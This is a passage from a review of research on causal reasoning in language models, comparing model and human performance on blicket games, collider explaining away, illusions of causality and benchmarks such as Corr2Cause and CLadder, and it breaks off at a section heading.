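Samiei and colleagues conclude that even strong models generally remain below the "top human" participants under AND. But they defined top humans as participants with perfect full-hypothesis accuracy, so this group scored 100% by definition and no model could have exceeded it. GPT-5 games chosen the same way would also score 100%. The definition fits 34 adults under AND and 48 under OR, but the top group has only six people for each rule, so the researchers must also have selected on something else, perhaps how few tests people needed. The average of all the adults is a fairer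 comparison, and GPT-5 beat it by 25 percentage points under AND.

GPT-5 was about as efficient as people, too. In the AND games it solved, it ran 10.4 tests on average, compared with 11.2 for the adults who succeeded and 8.5 for the top group. With 26 distinct hypotheses, no strategy can guarantee an answer in fewer than five tests. DeepSeek-reasoner and o4-mini needed only 8.0 and 7.5 tests in the few AND games they solved.

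When the models misidentified the objects, they most often got just one of the four wrong. Under the AND rule, a player who assumes that one cause is enough would make this mistake by leaving out the second blicket. A player could also get one object wrong by including one that isn't a blicket, and the published totals don't distinguish between these two errors.

### Adults who choose their own tests

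The inheritance view holds only if adults have the bias. In the experiment by Lucas and colleagues, only 25% of adults gave the AND answer after watching an AND machine. But when Samiei and colleagues let adults choose their own tests, 42 of the 51 with an AND machine named the right rule, and 34 of those 42 also got all the objects right. The other nine said the rule was OR. Adults can evidently find AND rules without much trouble.

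The two results are compatible, because a mild preference for OR could produce both. The demonstration by Lucas and colleagues left both rules possible, so the answer had to depend on prior beliefs. Someone who can keep testing can get evidence that rules out every OR hypothesis, and then the prior matters much less.

Better evidence explains only part of the choosers' advantage. The 306 adults, aged 22 to 35, formed three equal groups. Those who only watched a chooser's tests had the same evidence, but they named the right rule for AND machines 69% of the time, compared with 82% for the choosers. Perhaps people follow a test more closely when it bears on a hypothesis they already have in mind.

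The third group had to propose tests but saw the results of someone else's. Under the AND rule, 12% of them identified the right objects and 57% the right rule, the latter close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Samiei and colleagues infer that planning a test helps only if people then see its result. That seems plausible, but proposing one test and seeing the result of another may also be confusing, which would lower the scores regardless of how people normally learn.

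Even the choosers had more trouble with AND machines. They ran 9.6 tests on average with AND machines and 6.4 with OR machines. Those who solved an AND machine averaged 11.2 tests, so those who failed must have averaged only about 6.3, which is about when people with an OR machine usually stop. Those who failed may have settled on an OR explanation and seen no reason to test it further, though people who were simply less careful would also stop early.

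For adults, "bias" seems to mean a default assumption that they drop when they can look for evidence against it. This makes the weaker models look less human than they did in the study by GX-Chen and colleagues, which compared them with adults watching a demonstration. Adults who chose their own tests, as the models did, solved 67% of AND machines, while o4-mini solved 25% and DeepSeek-chat 4%. If models had simply absorbed the adult tendency from text, it would not be obvious why they have it so much more strongly than adults do.

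### Explaining away

A collider is a causal graph in which two independent causes share one effect. People make two typical mistakes about colliders, and other experiments have tested whether language models make them too.

In the earlier burglar alarm example, either an intruder or a strong wind can set off the alarm. Suppose that over 100 nights there is a strong wind on 20 and an intruder on 10, and that the two are independent.

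| | Wind | No wind |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder | 2 nights | 8 nights |
| No intruder | 18 nights | 72 nights |

Someone who knows only that the night was windy should put the chance of an intruder at 2 in 20, or 10%. For a calm night, the chance is 8 in 80, also 10%. The two causes are independent, so learning about the wind should not change the estimate as long as the person doesn't know whether the alarm went off.

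That changes once the alarm has gone off. The alarm sounds on 28 nights, 10 of them with an intruder, so the chance of an intruder is 36%. If the owner then learns that it was windy, only 20 of those nights remain possible, 2 of them with an intruder, so the chance falls back to 10%. If it was calm, the chance is 100%, because nothing else could have set off the alarm. Explaining away means lowering belief in one cause of a known effect after learning that another cause was present.

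People explain away, but usually by less than the probabilities warrant. They also tend to violate independence by treating the presence of one cause as a sign of the other. Both errors could come from thinking by association, in which people expect things that belong to the same story to occur together.

Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, looked for these errors in GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro, and compared the models with 48 undergraduates from an experiment Rehder and Waldmann published in 2017. The models and the students read about a collider in meteorology, economics or sociology. In one version, high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility, and a sentence explains how. They were then told the states of some variables and rated from 0 to 100 how likely another one was.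 There were eleven questions: three about the effect, two about one cause given only the other, and six about a cause when the effect was known to be present or absent.

All four models rated the effect as more likely when more of its causes were present, as the students did. The other questions divided them:

- GPT-4o explained away the most, followed by Claude 3 Opus and then the students.
- GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro got the direction wrong. Learning that one cause was present made them rate the other as more likely, even when the effect was already known.
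- Claude 3 Opus came closest to treating the causes as independent. GPT-4o treated them as slightly opposed, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro linked them even more strongly than the students did.

To summarize each set of answers, Dettki and colleagues fitted a small probabilistic model of the collider. In its simplest form, the probability of the effect is

1 / (1 + e^(−(wC₁ + wC₂ + b)))

where C₁ and C₂ are 1 if a cause is present and −1 if it is absent, w is the strength of each cause, and b covers everything else that might produce the effect. The average fitted strength was 1.06 for the students and 2.49 for GPT-4o. With the students' average values, the effect has a 23% chance of occurring when neither cause is present, 71% with one and 95% with both. With GPT-4o's, the figures are 1%, 68% and almost 100%.

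These values imply very different amounts of explaining away. When the effect has occurred, the students' values imply a 78% probability of the first cause if the second is absent and 60% if it is present. For GPT-4o, the probability falls from 97% to 51%. When the fit allowed the two causes to have different strengths, its predictions correlated at 0.89 with Claude 3 Opus's answers, 0.88 with GPT-4o's and 0.78 with the students', so by this measure the two better models were more consistent than people.

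The students and most of the language models showed signs of association, though. Dettki and colleagues also fitted the "mutation sampler", a psychological model in which a reasoner imagines a few possible states of the world, starting from one where everything is present or everything is absent. With only a few samples, those extreme states get too much weight, so the causes seem correlated. Adding the sampler improved the fit for the students and for every language model except GPT-4o, although the improvement for Claude 3 Opus was tiny.

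### More than twenty models

The larger follow-up, *Are LLMs Biased Like Humans?* (2026), tested more than twenty models on the same eleven tasks. Most of them explained away strongly and treated the causes as independent, so they showed neither of the typical human errors. The study describes their reasoning as more rule-like than people's. A minority linked the causes as people do.

The researchers then replaced the everyday topics with abstract ones in one variation and added irrelevant text to the prompt in another. With irrelevant text, many models explained away less and violated independence more often, though still less than people had in the original version. Asking a model to reason step by step before answering largely restored its explaining away. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave much the same pattern of answers in all eight combinations of material and prompt. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's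 answers varied a lot when it had to answer immediately and much less when it could reason first.

This is good evidence that models have become better at this kind of judgement. Gemini Pro failed to explain away in the 2025 study, while a later model with a similar name explained away reliably. The improvement is also a problem for any simple version of the inheritance view, because all of these models learned from text by people who make both errors. But the generations differ in more than size, so we can't attribute the improvement to size alone.

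Some of the difference between models and people may come from how the experiments were designed. The models typed a number, but the students used a slider that started at 50, which could have pulled their ratings towards the middle and made their explaining away look weaker. The prompts also didn't say whether to consider causes that the story left out. People seem to have allowed for such causes, while most models answered as though the two named causes were the only ones. Outside a laboratory, the human assumption is often the better one, since something unmentioned, such as a cat, can set off an alarm.

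The collider results are also weaker evidence about the preference for OR than they might seem. Explaining away is the right response only if either cause can produce the effect alone. If the alarm needed both wind and an intruder, it would sound on just two of the 100 nights, with an intruder on both, so learning about the wind would change nothing. A model with a severe disjunctive bias could therefore explain away as well as an unbiased one, although strong explaining away does show that a model isn't just associating the causes with each other. The stories described each cause as working separately, so an OR-like reading was reasonable, and the fitted values for GPT-4o show that one cause was usually enough. Dettki and colleagues leave causes that work only in combination for future tests.

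A collider question also provides the causal graph and asks for a probability, whereas the player in a blicket test has to discover which objects are causes. The models in the 2025 study also relied on background knowledge more than the students did, so "rule-like" reasoning can still depend on whether the story is about cities or the weather. When Dettki and colleagues let the two causes have different strengths, the fitted strengths differed by at least 0.45 for every language model but by only 0.12 for the average student.

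### Seeing causes where there are none

Models do less well when the right answer is that there is no evidence of a causal link. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, adapted a task that psychologists use to study illusions of causality. A participant reads about a series of patients, some of whom took a medicine and some of whom recovered. The usual measure of the link is

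ΔP = P(recovery | medicine) − P(recovery | no medicine)

If 40 of 100 patients recover with the medicine and 40 of 100 recover without it, ΔP is zero and the records give no reason to think the medicine works. People often think it does, because they notice the 40 patients who took it and got better.

Carro and colleagues wrote 1,000 such cases, each with 20 to 100 patients and a ΔP of zero, and asked three models to rate the treatment from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective). GPT-4o-mini's average rating was 76, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 41 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's was 33. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered zero only about a fifth of the time, and GPT-4o-mini never did.

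Knowledge of real drugs can't explain much of the result. Some cases involved real treatments, such as paracetamol for fever, and a model that knows paracetamol works has a good reason not to answer zero, but the ratings were no lower for invented diseases and medicines. A better objection is that the models had to give a number without working anything out. Comparing two proportions is easy for a model that can write down the counts, and Carro and colleagues didn't try chain of thought. They also had no human participants, and they suggest that models may avoid the ends of a rating scale. The study establishes a weakness in three models from 2024, but it can't show whether later models have outgrown it.

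Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*. People and models read two stories with a suggestive coincidence, such as a surge in emails shortly before a decision about a promotion, and rated how connected the events were from 1 to 7, where 4 meant uncertain. People gave an average of 4.3, while GPT-3.5 gave 4.4, GPT-4o 5.9, GPT-5 5.5 and GPT-5.2 6.2. On this question, the later OpenAI models were further from "uncertain" than GPT-3.5.

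The models did respond to evidence. When Mai and colleagues changed the order of events so that a link made little sense, GPT-5.2's rating fell to 2.6, and when they added records proving the link, it rose to 7.0. But a hint got a rating almost as high as proof. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped, though the nine models' average was still 11% above the human average. The test used only two stories, so the newer models may also have a reasonable belief about office politics that the scale counts as an error.

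Mai and colleagues' other two tasks are weaker evidence. In one, participants read about the members of two communities and pick a teammate from one of them. The larger community has 18 good deeds and 8 bad ones, and the smaller has 9 and 4. Since the proportions are equal, the researchers count it as an illusion if participants choose the smaller community significantly less than half the time. GPT-5 chose it 13% of the time, compared with 46% for people. But choosing the larger community can be sensible because there is more evidence about it. Someone who starts out thinking that every proportion of good deeds is equally likely should estimate 19/28, or 68%, for the larger community and 10/15, or 67%, for the smaller one, so a perfectly rational player with that starting point would always pick the larger.

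The review *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) describes illusions of causality in people too. It adds that when watching alone produces the illusion, personal involvement doesn't make the perceived link stronger. Since people have the illusion, the view that models inherit it from them could explain why models share the error. But neither that view nor the view that stronger models outgrow such errors easily explains why GPT-5.2 shows the illusion more strongly than people do.

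### Newer models on harder problems

*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites results from BabyReasoningBench, where larger models did better than smaller ones at blicket problems, but all the models tested were small and remained far from revising their hypotheses flexibly. In *AdaExploreBench*, Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave much newer models a task similar to the blicket task. The models make decisions such as whether to reschedule a factory order. Each case has eight measurements, three of which matter, and the model can invent test cases to see how well each of four actions would work.

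The hidden rule comes from one of four families, including versions of AND and OR. Each of the three relevant measurements gets a score for how far it is past a threshold. The lowest score decides the outcome under the AND version, so a single low score is enough to limit it. Under the OR version, the highest score decides. The models' prompt defines all four families, so it includes AND as a possible rule.

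Partway through the game, the rule changes without warning. Even before that, Gemini 3.8 Flash named exactly the right three measurements in only 44% of games, and GPT-6 Sol did so in 38%. Their most common mistake was to leave out at least one of the three without adding a wrong one, which Gemini did in 55% of games and GPT-6 Sol in 47%. Missing a real cause is also the typical result of assuming OR when the rule is AND. But these figures combine all four families, so we can't tell from Wang and colleagues' results whether the newest models still do worse on AND rules. The results do show that a model can miss causes in a larger problem even after reading a description of the possible rules.

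A newer result on colliders runs against the trend in the studies by Dettki and colleagues. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tests 13 models on driving scenes, and some of its questions require the model to recognize that two unrelated causes become statistically linked once their shared effect is known, which is also why explaining away works. Models with higher overall accuracy tended to do worse on these questions, with a correlation of −0.62. With only 13 models, the data are compatible with a correlation anywhere from about −0.9 to −0.1. The questions also have only two possible answers, so some of the weaker models' success may come from favouring whichever is more common.

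*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) poses a similar problem, because the model sees only cases that share an outcome. The model designs drones and gets damage reports only from those that return. In one scenario, a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone, so drones with broken antennas are more likely to survive. Many of the returning drones therefore have broken antennas, which makes strengthening the antenna seem wise. The model can send out up to 200 drones in small batches to investigate before it submits a final design.

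When Chen and colleagues removed this selection from the data, the average survival rate rose from 63.8% to 72.5% for models that could experiment. The best possible designs reach 78% to 85%, depending on the scenario. Among 30 models, Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 68.0%, ahead of the later Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 scored 66.8% on its ordinary setting, 67.8% with more thinking and 65.4% with the most. Differences of a point or two are well within the variation between scenarios, so they don't mean that newer models or longer thinking hurt performance, but neither clearly improved it.

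## The view that models repeat causal language without inferring causes

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Parrots* that a language model answers causal questions correctly when it can recite what people have already written about causes. They reject the assumption, shared by the two previous views, that a model works out causes from evidence, with or without a bias. If they are right, a larger model should know more causal facts but be little better at working out new ones.

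### The causal parrots argument

Zečević and colleagues use the example of altitude and temperature. A scientist could measure both in many cities and mountain ranges and infer that higher altitude causes lower temperatures. A language model can learn this conclusion from Wikipedia without the measurements. The model will also learn false claims from the text it is trained on, which could explain why models answer some causal questions well and others badly.

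The argument starts from the causal hierarchy theorem, under which observations alone can't determine what an intervention would do without assumptions about what causes what. Models answer some causal questions correctly, even though they are trained only on text and never intervene in the world during training, which might seem to rule out causal inference regardless of the amount of data or number of parameters. Zečević and colleagues suggest that models can do this because the text itself contains the causal assumptions.

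They illustrate this with a real correlation. Countries that eat more chocolate per person have more Nobel laureates, probably because wealth increases both. In a simplified version, half of all countries are wealthy. A wealthy country eats a lot of chocolate if one coin lands heads and has many laureates if another does, and a poor country has neither. A quarter of all countries have many laureates, but half of those that eat a lot of chocolate do. Someone with only these figures might think that chocolate helps. If they also knew that wealth is the common cause, they could tell that making a country eat more chocolate would leave its chance of many laureates at a quarter. A model trained on text saying that wealth explains both can give the same answer without analysing any figures.

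Zečević and colleagues conjecture that models answer causal questions correctly only when the training text contained the relevant fact and repeating it was the best way to predict that text. They accept that they can't prove this, because they would have to trace the facts in the training data and show that repeating them was optimal. Their experiments test only whether models' answers match facts that the text probably contained.

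The theorem limits what can be inferred from observations without causal assumptions, but a model could learn the rules of causal inference from textbooks and apply them to assumptions given in a question. In a blicket test, the model also receives the results of its own interventions. The argument therefore explains how a model could answer correctly without inferring causes, but it doesn't show that every correct answer is produced that way.

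### Early tests

Zečević and colleagues tested GPT-3, two other early models (Luminous and OPT) and later GPT-4. One set of 20 questions described chains such as "A causes B, B causes C" and asked whether one variable in the chain causes another. GPT-3 got 45% right, Luminous 50% and OPT 20%, although answering "yes" every time would have scored 75%. GPT-4 got all 20 right, but an earlier version of the questions was online before OpenAI trained it, so its training data may have included them.

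A second set replaced the letters with phrases, some about invented things called "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg". GPT-3 answered none of the six questions about invented things correctly, and GPT-4 answered all six. On a third task, which needed only recall, GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3. The models had to say which variables cause which in systems with a published causal graph, such as one about the causes and symptoms of lung cancer. On the five graphs with scores for both models, GPT-4 averaged fewer wrong arrows than GPT-3 on one, the same number on another and more on three.

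GPT-4 did better than GPT-3 on unfamiliar words but not on familiar facts, which is close to the opposite of what the parrot view predicts about size. But the tests were small, and GPT-4 differs from GPT-3 in more than size. Zečević and colleagues concluded that the models were "weak" parrots because they often failed to recite even facts that their training text probably contained.

### Inferring causes from correlations

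*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a benchmark that uses letters as variables so that models cannot answer by recalling facts. Each item lists which variables correlate and which are independent, states that there are no hidden variables, and gives a causal claim. The task is to determine whether the claim must be true.

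A small item in the benchmark's format might state that A correlates with C, B correlates with C, and A is independent of B. The claim is that A directly causes C. One can check it with the PC algorithm, a standard method that Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour developed for finding causal graphs:

1. Draw a line between every pair of variables, then erase the line between any two that are independent. A and B are independent, so only the lines A–C and B–C remain.
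2. Look for colliders. If C caused A and B, or if C stood between them in a chain, A and B would correlate. They don't, so both arrows must point into C.
3. Work out the direction of any remaining lines by ruling out directions that would create a loop or a new collider. Here there are none left.
4. Check the claim against every graph that is still possible. Only one is, and in it A directly causes C, so the claim is valid.

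The answer reverses if we make a small change and suppose that A and B correlate but become independent once C is known. Then A could cause C and C cause B, the chain could run the other way, or C could cause both. The claim holds in only one of these three graphs, so it isn't valid. Most of the benchmark's 1,162 test items are much longer, with five or six variables.

Only about 15% of the claims in the test set are valid, so a model that rejects every claim gets about 85% accuracy. Jin and colleagues therefore use the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines precision (the share of accepted claims that are valid) with recall (the share of valid claims that are accepted). GPT-4 scored 29.1, only slightly above the 26.4 a model would get by accepting every claim, as one version of GPT-3 did. Random guessing scored 20.4. The best of the 17 models, with 33.4, was BART MNLI, a much smaller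 model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

Training on the benchmark's own examples raised scores greatly, and the best fine-tuned model, a version of RoBERTa, reached 94.7. Changing the letters in the test items would not affect a model that had learned the PC algorithm, but when Jin and colleagues reversed the alphabet, so that A became Z and B became Y, the RoBERTa model's score fell to 67.9. It fell to 55.5 when they reworded the claims.

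Size helped a little with the renamed variables. In each of the six families where Jin and colleagues fine-tuned more than one size, the largest model scored highest on this test. The smallest fine-tuned GPT-3 scored 41.6 and the largest 47.0, while GPT-2 went from 31.7 to 44.0. On the reworded claims, larger models did better in some families and slightly worse in others.

### Reasoning models and the staged procedure

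Reasoning models do far better without fine-tuning. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini and two versions of DeepSeek-R1 on the whole test set in two ways. The first used a single prompt that named the four steps of the PC algorithm and asked for an answer. The second used a separate prompt for each step, and a short program converted the model's output into a standard form for the next step.

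| Model | F1, single prompt | F1, four stages |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 66.3 | 83.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.6 | 79.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70-billion-parameter version | 48.6 | 65.3 |

The staged procedure used about three times as many tokens. When o3-mini and the full DeepSeek-R1 followed it, they made almost no mistakes in finding the lines and colliders, and most of their errors came in the last two steps. *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that a similar series of questions improved the scores of five models. The gains persisted when variables were renamed and claims were reworded, which suggests that following the steps makes a model less dependent on exact wording.

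The increase from GPT-4's 29 to o3-mini's 66 is harder to interpret. Even the single prompt specified which algorithm o3-mini should use, and the main comparison doesn't include an ordinary model with the same prompt. The benchmark had also been public for about two years, and Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar used its original items, not the versions with renamed variables. Still, the staged results are good evidence that a reasoning model can carry out a causal inference procedure on variables with no real-world meaning, though they don't show whether the model would have chosen that procedure without being told to.

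The difference between the two DeepSeek models can't be attributed to size alone either, because the smaller one is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to imitate the full model, which has about 685 billion parameters.

### Three kinds of causal question

Some of the same researchers also created CLadder in 2023. It contains about 10,000 yes-or-no questions on three levels, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls the rungs of the ladder of causation. For a story about a drug and freckles, the questions might be:

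- Association: are patients who take the drug more likely to have freckles?
- Intervention: would taking the drug make freckles more likely?
- Counterfactual: would a particular patient who took the drug and has freckles have had them anyway?

As *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes, a program computes each answer from a causal graph, and templates turn the problem into ordinary language. One intervention question gives these figures:

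| | Not assigned the drug treatment | Assigned the drug treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Took all their assigned drugs | 18% | 59% |
| Have freckles | 30% | 29% |

The question is whether taking all the assigned drugs increases the chance of freckles. Comparing patients who took the drugs with those who didn't could mislead, because something unobserved may affect both drug-taking and freckles. Comparing patients by assignment instead avoids this problem if the assignment can affect freckles only through the drugs. The assignment raised drug-taking by 41 percentage points and lowered the chance of freckles by 1 point. The estimated effect of taking the drugs is therefore −1/41, a fall of about 2.4 percentage points, so the answer is no.

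A model could also answer "no" because its training data contained no claim that medicines cause freckles. The correct answer is therefore weak evidence that it did the calculation.

Shrestha, Malberg and Groh (2025) report in *From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets?* that GPT-4 originally got 62% of CLadder questions right, or 70% with a prompt that set out the steps of a causal analysis. GPT-3.5 got 52%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. When Shrestha and colleagues tested 13 newer models on questions with familiar topics, GPT-4o got 84% and DeepSeek-R1 got 89%. The 13 models averaged 67% on counterfactual questions, compared with 84% on each of the other two kinds.

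### Questions newer than the training data

A high score is evidence of causal inference only if the model couldn't have earned it by recall. *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (2024) collected 39 datasets and tasks and concluded that many of them test only whether a model can repeat causal statements from its training data. One remedy is to ask about events more recent than that data.

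*Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* did this with articles that the BBC and the Guardian published between January and April 2024. GPT-3.5 turned the articles into questions, each with a short background passage and several possible causes or effects. The hard version also included misleading, false cause-and-effect pairs that GPT-3.5 generated. The table compares the results with those on three earlier benchmarks: COPA, whose text dates from before 2011; e-CARE, whose text dates from before 2020; and CausalNet, whose text was written by ChatGPT.

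| Model | COPA | e-CARE | CausalNet | 2024 news, easy | 2024 news, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 99.1% | 86.1% | 93.3% | 75.8% | 69.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94.8% | 81.4% | 89.7% | 73.2% | 67.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 93.7% | 77.8% | 85.7% | 71.5% | 65.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% | 68.4% | 67.3% | 61.6% | 56.5% |

Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model, lost 30 percentage points from COPA to the hard news questions, while Llama 2 lost 19. Claude's lead over Llama 2 fell from 24 points to 13. This is roughly what we would expect if models repeat causal language without inferring causes, because the stronger model's advantage was largest on old material, where the answers could have been in its training data.

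But the news questions may simply be harder. GPT-3.5 wrote them, and the hard version was partly meant to mislead. Newer material wasn't always harder, since three of the four models did better on CausalNet than on the older e-CARE. Each news question also came with a passage about the events, so a model might fail because it misread the passage, not because it lacked a memorized fact. A better test would have the same people write similar questions about old and new events.

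### Replacing meaningful names

Another approach is to keep the problem but remove the words that a model might know something about. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) replaced names in CLadder questions with placeholders but kept the causal graph and the percentages. For example, "smoking" might become X1 and "cancer" X2. They tested five models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters and nine with 70 billion or more. They also replaced every noun in questions from e-CARE and from CRASS, which asks what would have happened if something had been different.

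| Benchmark | Smaller models: original | Placeholders | Drop | Larger models: original | Placeholders | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder (intervention) | 62% | 54% | 8 points | 64% | 57% | 7 points |
| CRASS | 75% | 48% | 27 points | 92% | 62% | 30 points |
| e-CARE | 68% | 57% | 11 points | 81% | 63% | 18 points |

(The averages for smaller models on CRASS and e-CARE leave out Qwen2.5-7B, which gave the same answer every time.)

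The drops don't shrink with model size. On CLadder they are about the same for smaller and larger models, and on the other two benchmarks they are bigger for the larger models. Among the smaller models, accuracy on CLadder falls by 21 points for stories about vaccines and 12 points for stories about smoking, but rises by 9 points for stories about water. Yu and Zhou conclude that models rely on prior knowledge of familiar topics.

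The drops on CRASS and e-CARE are weak evidence about reasoning, however, because those questions depend on knowledge of the things they mention. A glass that falls on a stone floor will probably break, but nobody can tell what will happen if an X1 falls on an X2. Larger models have learned more about objects like glasses and floors, so their scores can fall further when the nouns are replaced. They still scored higher than the smaller models on all three benchmarks after the change.

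CLadder is a fairer test, since its questions contain the necessary percentages. But the automatic replacement garbled some of the questions. In Yu and Zhou's printed version of the freckles question, the percentages for freckles become percentages for X3, while the question asks about the chance of X2, so a careful reader could give the intended answer only by guessing what went wrong.

Yu and Zhou argue that awkward wording can't explain most of the drop in accuracy, because the drop vanished on CLadder questions that already used nonsense words. That check is weak because none of the five models used for it had much accuracy to lose on those questions. Three were already scoring near chance, and the other two gave almost the same answer every time.

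The models in the table also had to answer without writing out any working. Few people could do the freckles calculation that way. Yu and Zhou separately tested DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers. Its score fell by only 3 points on CLadder, but by 16 on CRASS and 15 on e-CARE. These figures are less reliable because about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer.

Shrestha and colleagues did a similar experiment in which models could write before giving a final answer. The researchers took 1,000 CLadder questions on familiar topics, had GPT-4o replace the variables with random four-letter words, and checked the reworded questions by hand.

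| Model | Familiar words | Random words | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.9% | 53.8% | 11.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.7% | 77.1% | 2.6 points |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 79.3% | 5.0 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.1% | 86.9% | 2.2 points |
| o3-mini | 86.3% | 87.1% | none |

Here the drop does shrink with model size. The two Llama models are the best comparison because they are from the same family, and the larger one lost about a quarter as much as the smaller one. In the corresponding pair in *Caliper*, the larger model lost more. Llama 3.1 8B lost 6 points on intervention questions, and the slightly newer Llama 3.3 70B lost 10.

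The two studies used different mixes of questions, but much of their disagreement probably comes from whether the models could write out a calculation. A large model that has to answer at once may fall back on what it learned in training about smoking or vaccines, which is less necessary when it can work through the percentages. Shrestha and colleagues also read 100 wrong answers each from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The smaller model relied on intuition instead of calculation in 40 of its answers, and the larger one in 23.

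### Patterns in the questions

A model can also do well on questions that use random words by learning patterns in a benchmark's questions. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found that CLadder's generator leaves many clues to the answers in its questions. Comparing the first two percentages and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease" is enough to answer many intervention questions. They trained a random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, on surface features of the questions, and it got 87% right.

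Language models can also learn these patterns. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters that initially scored between 52% and 64%. After 16,000 examples, all four scored above 94%, and the smaller models improved about as quickly as the larger ones. CLadder has been public since 2023, so recent models may have been trained on similar examples. Shrestha and colleagues found no sign that their models had memorized CLadder questions, but a model can learn patterns in how the questions are generated without memorizing any of them.

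Clarke and colleagues then removed information that a causal analysis should need. Without the background and the causal graph, five leading models' scores fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This small drop is limited evidence against causal reasoning, because comparing two percentages is the correct calculation if nothing else affects both the cause and the effect, and a model may be able to guess the missing graph from the names of the variables. The results without the percentages are stronger evidence. The models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance on questions that no calculation could answer, so they must have used general knowledge or patterns in the wording.

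The leading models also did no better than chance on CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions with abstract names, scoring 49% to 52%. That suggests their skill on CLadder is narrow, but it doesn't show that they use the same shortcuts as the random forest. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, got 79% of the CounterBench questions right, so models that had learned the same shortcuts should have done well too.

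### Facts and procedures

A model can't rely on recalled facts to answer questions about a randomly generated system whose variables have meaningless names. Nobody has written that "xacx" causes "msad", yet DeepSeek-R1 scored 87% on questions with such names. Recall also can't explain GPT-5's success with machines that run on "nexioms", or any success in randomly generated laboratories such as *CausaLab*'s. The original conjecture, that a model answers a causal question correctly only if the fact was in its training text, is therefore false for recent models.

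Defenders of this view could reply that training text contains procedures as well as facts. A model may have read about the PC algorithm, or learned from worked examples to divide one difference by another, as in the freckles question. Zečević and colleagues made a similar point when they gave GPT-3 worked examples of causal chains and its score rose from 45% to 100%. They compared it to a child who follows the steps of a mathematical method without understanding them. Training on simulators with meaningless variables could likewise teach a model a procedure without any facts about the world.

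But a statistics student also learns the PC algorithm from a book, and we wouldn't call the student a parrot for using it correctly on new data. How widely a model can apply the procedure matters more. The fine-tuned RoBERTa model did much worse when the variables were given different letters, so what it had learned was tied to the benchmark. With the staged prompts, o3-mini could follow the algorithm through problems it had probably never seen, but the prompts listed the steps to take, and the questions stated that there were no hidden variables. A scientist with real data has to choose the method and judge whether that assumption is safe.

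## Whether size itself helps

GPT-5 solved more AND machines than GPT-5-mini, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how the two differ. Alibaba's Qwen3 family allows a cleaner comparison, and several researchers have tested it at sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

Even the Qwen3 models differ in training as well as size. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the largest models went through four stages of training after pretraining, while the smaller ones learned by imitating the larger ones, which took about a tenth of the computing time. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) lists the 32-billion-parameter model among those trained in four stages and the models from 0.6 to 14 billion among those trained by imitation. Comparing the 8- and 14-billion models therefore isolates the effect of size better than a comparison that includes the 32-billion model.

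### Number rules and confirmation bias

Confirmation bias means choosing tests expected to agree with one's current guess over tests that could refute it. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason showed 29 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to work out what rule the numbers followed. They could propose other triples, and he told them whether each one fitted. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and get a yes. But the rule was any three increasing numbers, so only a triple that breaks the guess, such as 1, 2, 3, would reveal the mistake.

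Wason measured this with the ratio of tests that contradicted a person's current guess to tests that agreed with it. The six people whose first announced rule was correct had an average ratio of 1.79, compared with 0.24 for the others. Eventually, 21 of the 29 people found the rule.

Jhaveri and colleagues adapted the game for language models, with 16 hidden rules in the test set. Each game starts with a triple that fits four of the rules, one of which is the hidden rule. In each of 45 rounds, the model guesses the rule, proposes a triple, and learns whether the triple fits. A game counts as solved if any guess is right. Each model played 80 games, using each of 20 starting triples once with each of its four rules.

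One starting triple was 97, 67, 37, which fits these rules:

- All three numbers are prime.
- No number is larger than the one before it.
- All three numbers are positive.
- At least one number is prime.

Suppose a model guesses that all the numbers must be prime. Testing 11, 7, 5, which fits the guess, is useless because that triple fits all four rules. Testing 9, 8, 4, which doesn't fit the guess, will get a yes under the second and third rules and a no under the other two, so it provides one bit of information if the four rules are equally likely.

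The psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that preferring tests that agree with a guess isn't necessarily a bias. If the model had guessed "all positive" and the hidden rule was "all prime", then 9, 8, 4 would agree with the guess but get a "no", which would refute it. Tests that agree with a guess can refute it whenever the guess is too broad. Jhaveri and colleagues kept Wason's measure because most of their hidden rules are broad. But some are narrow, such as "all cube numbers", so the ratio is only a rough measure of bias.

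### More success with the same bias

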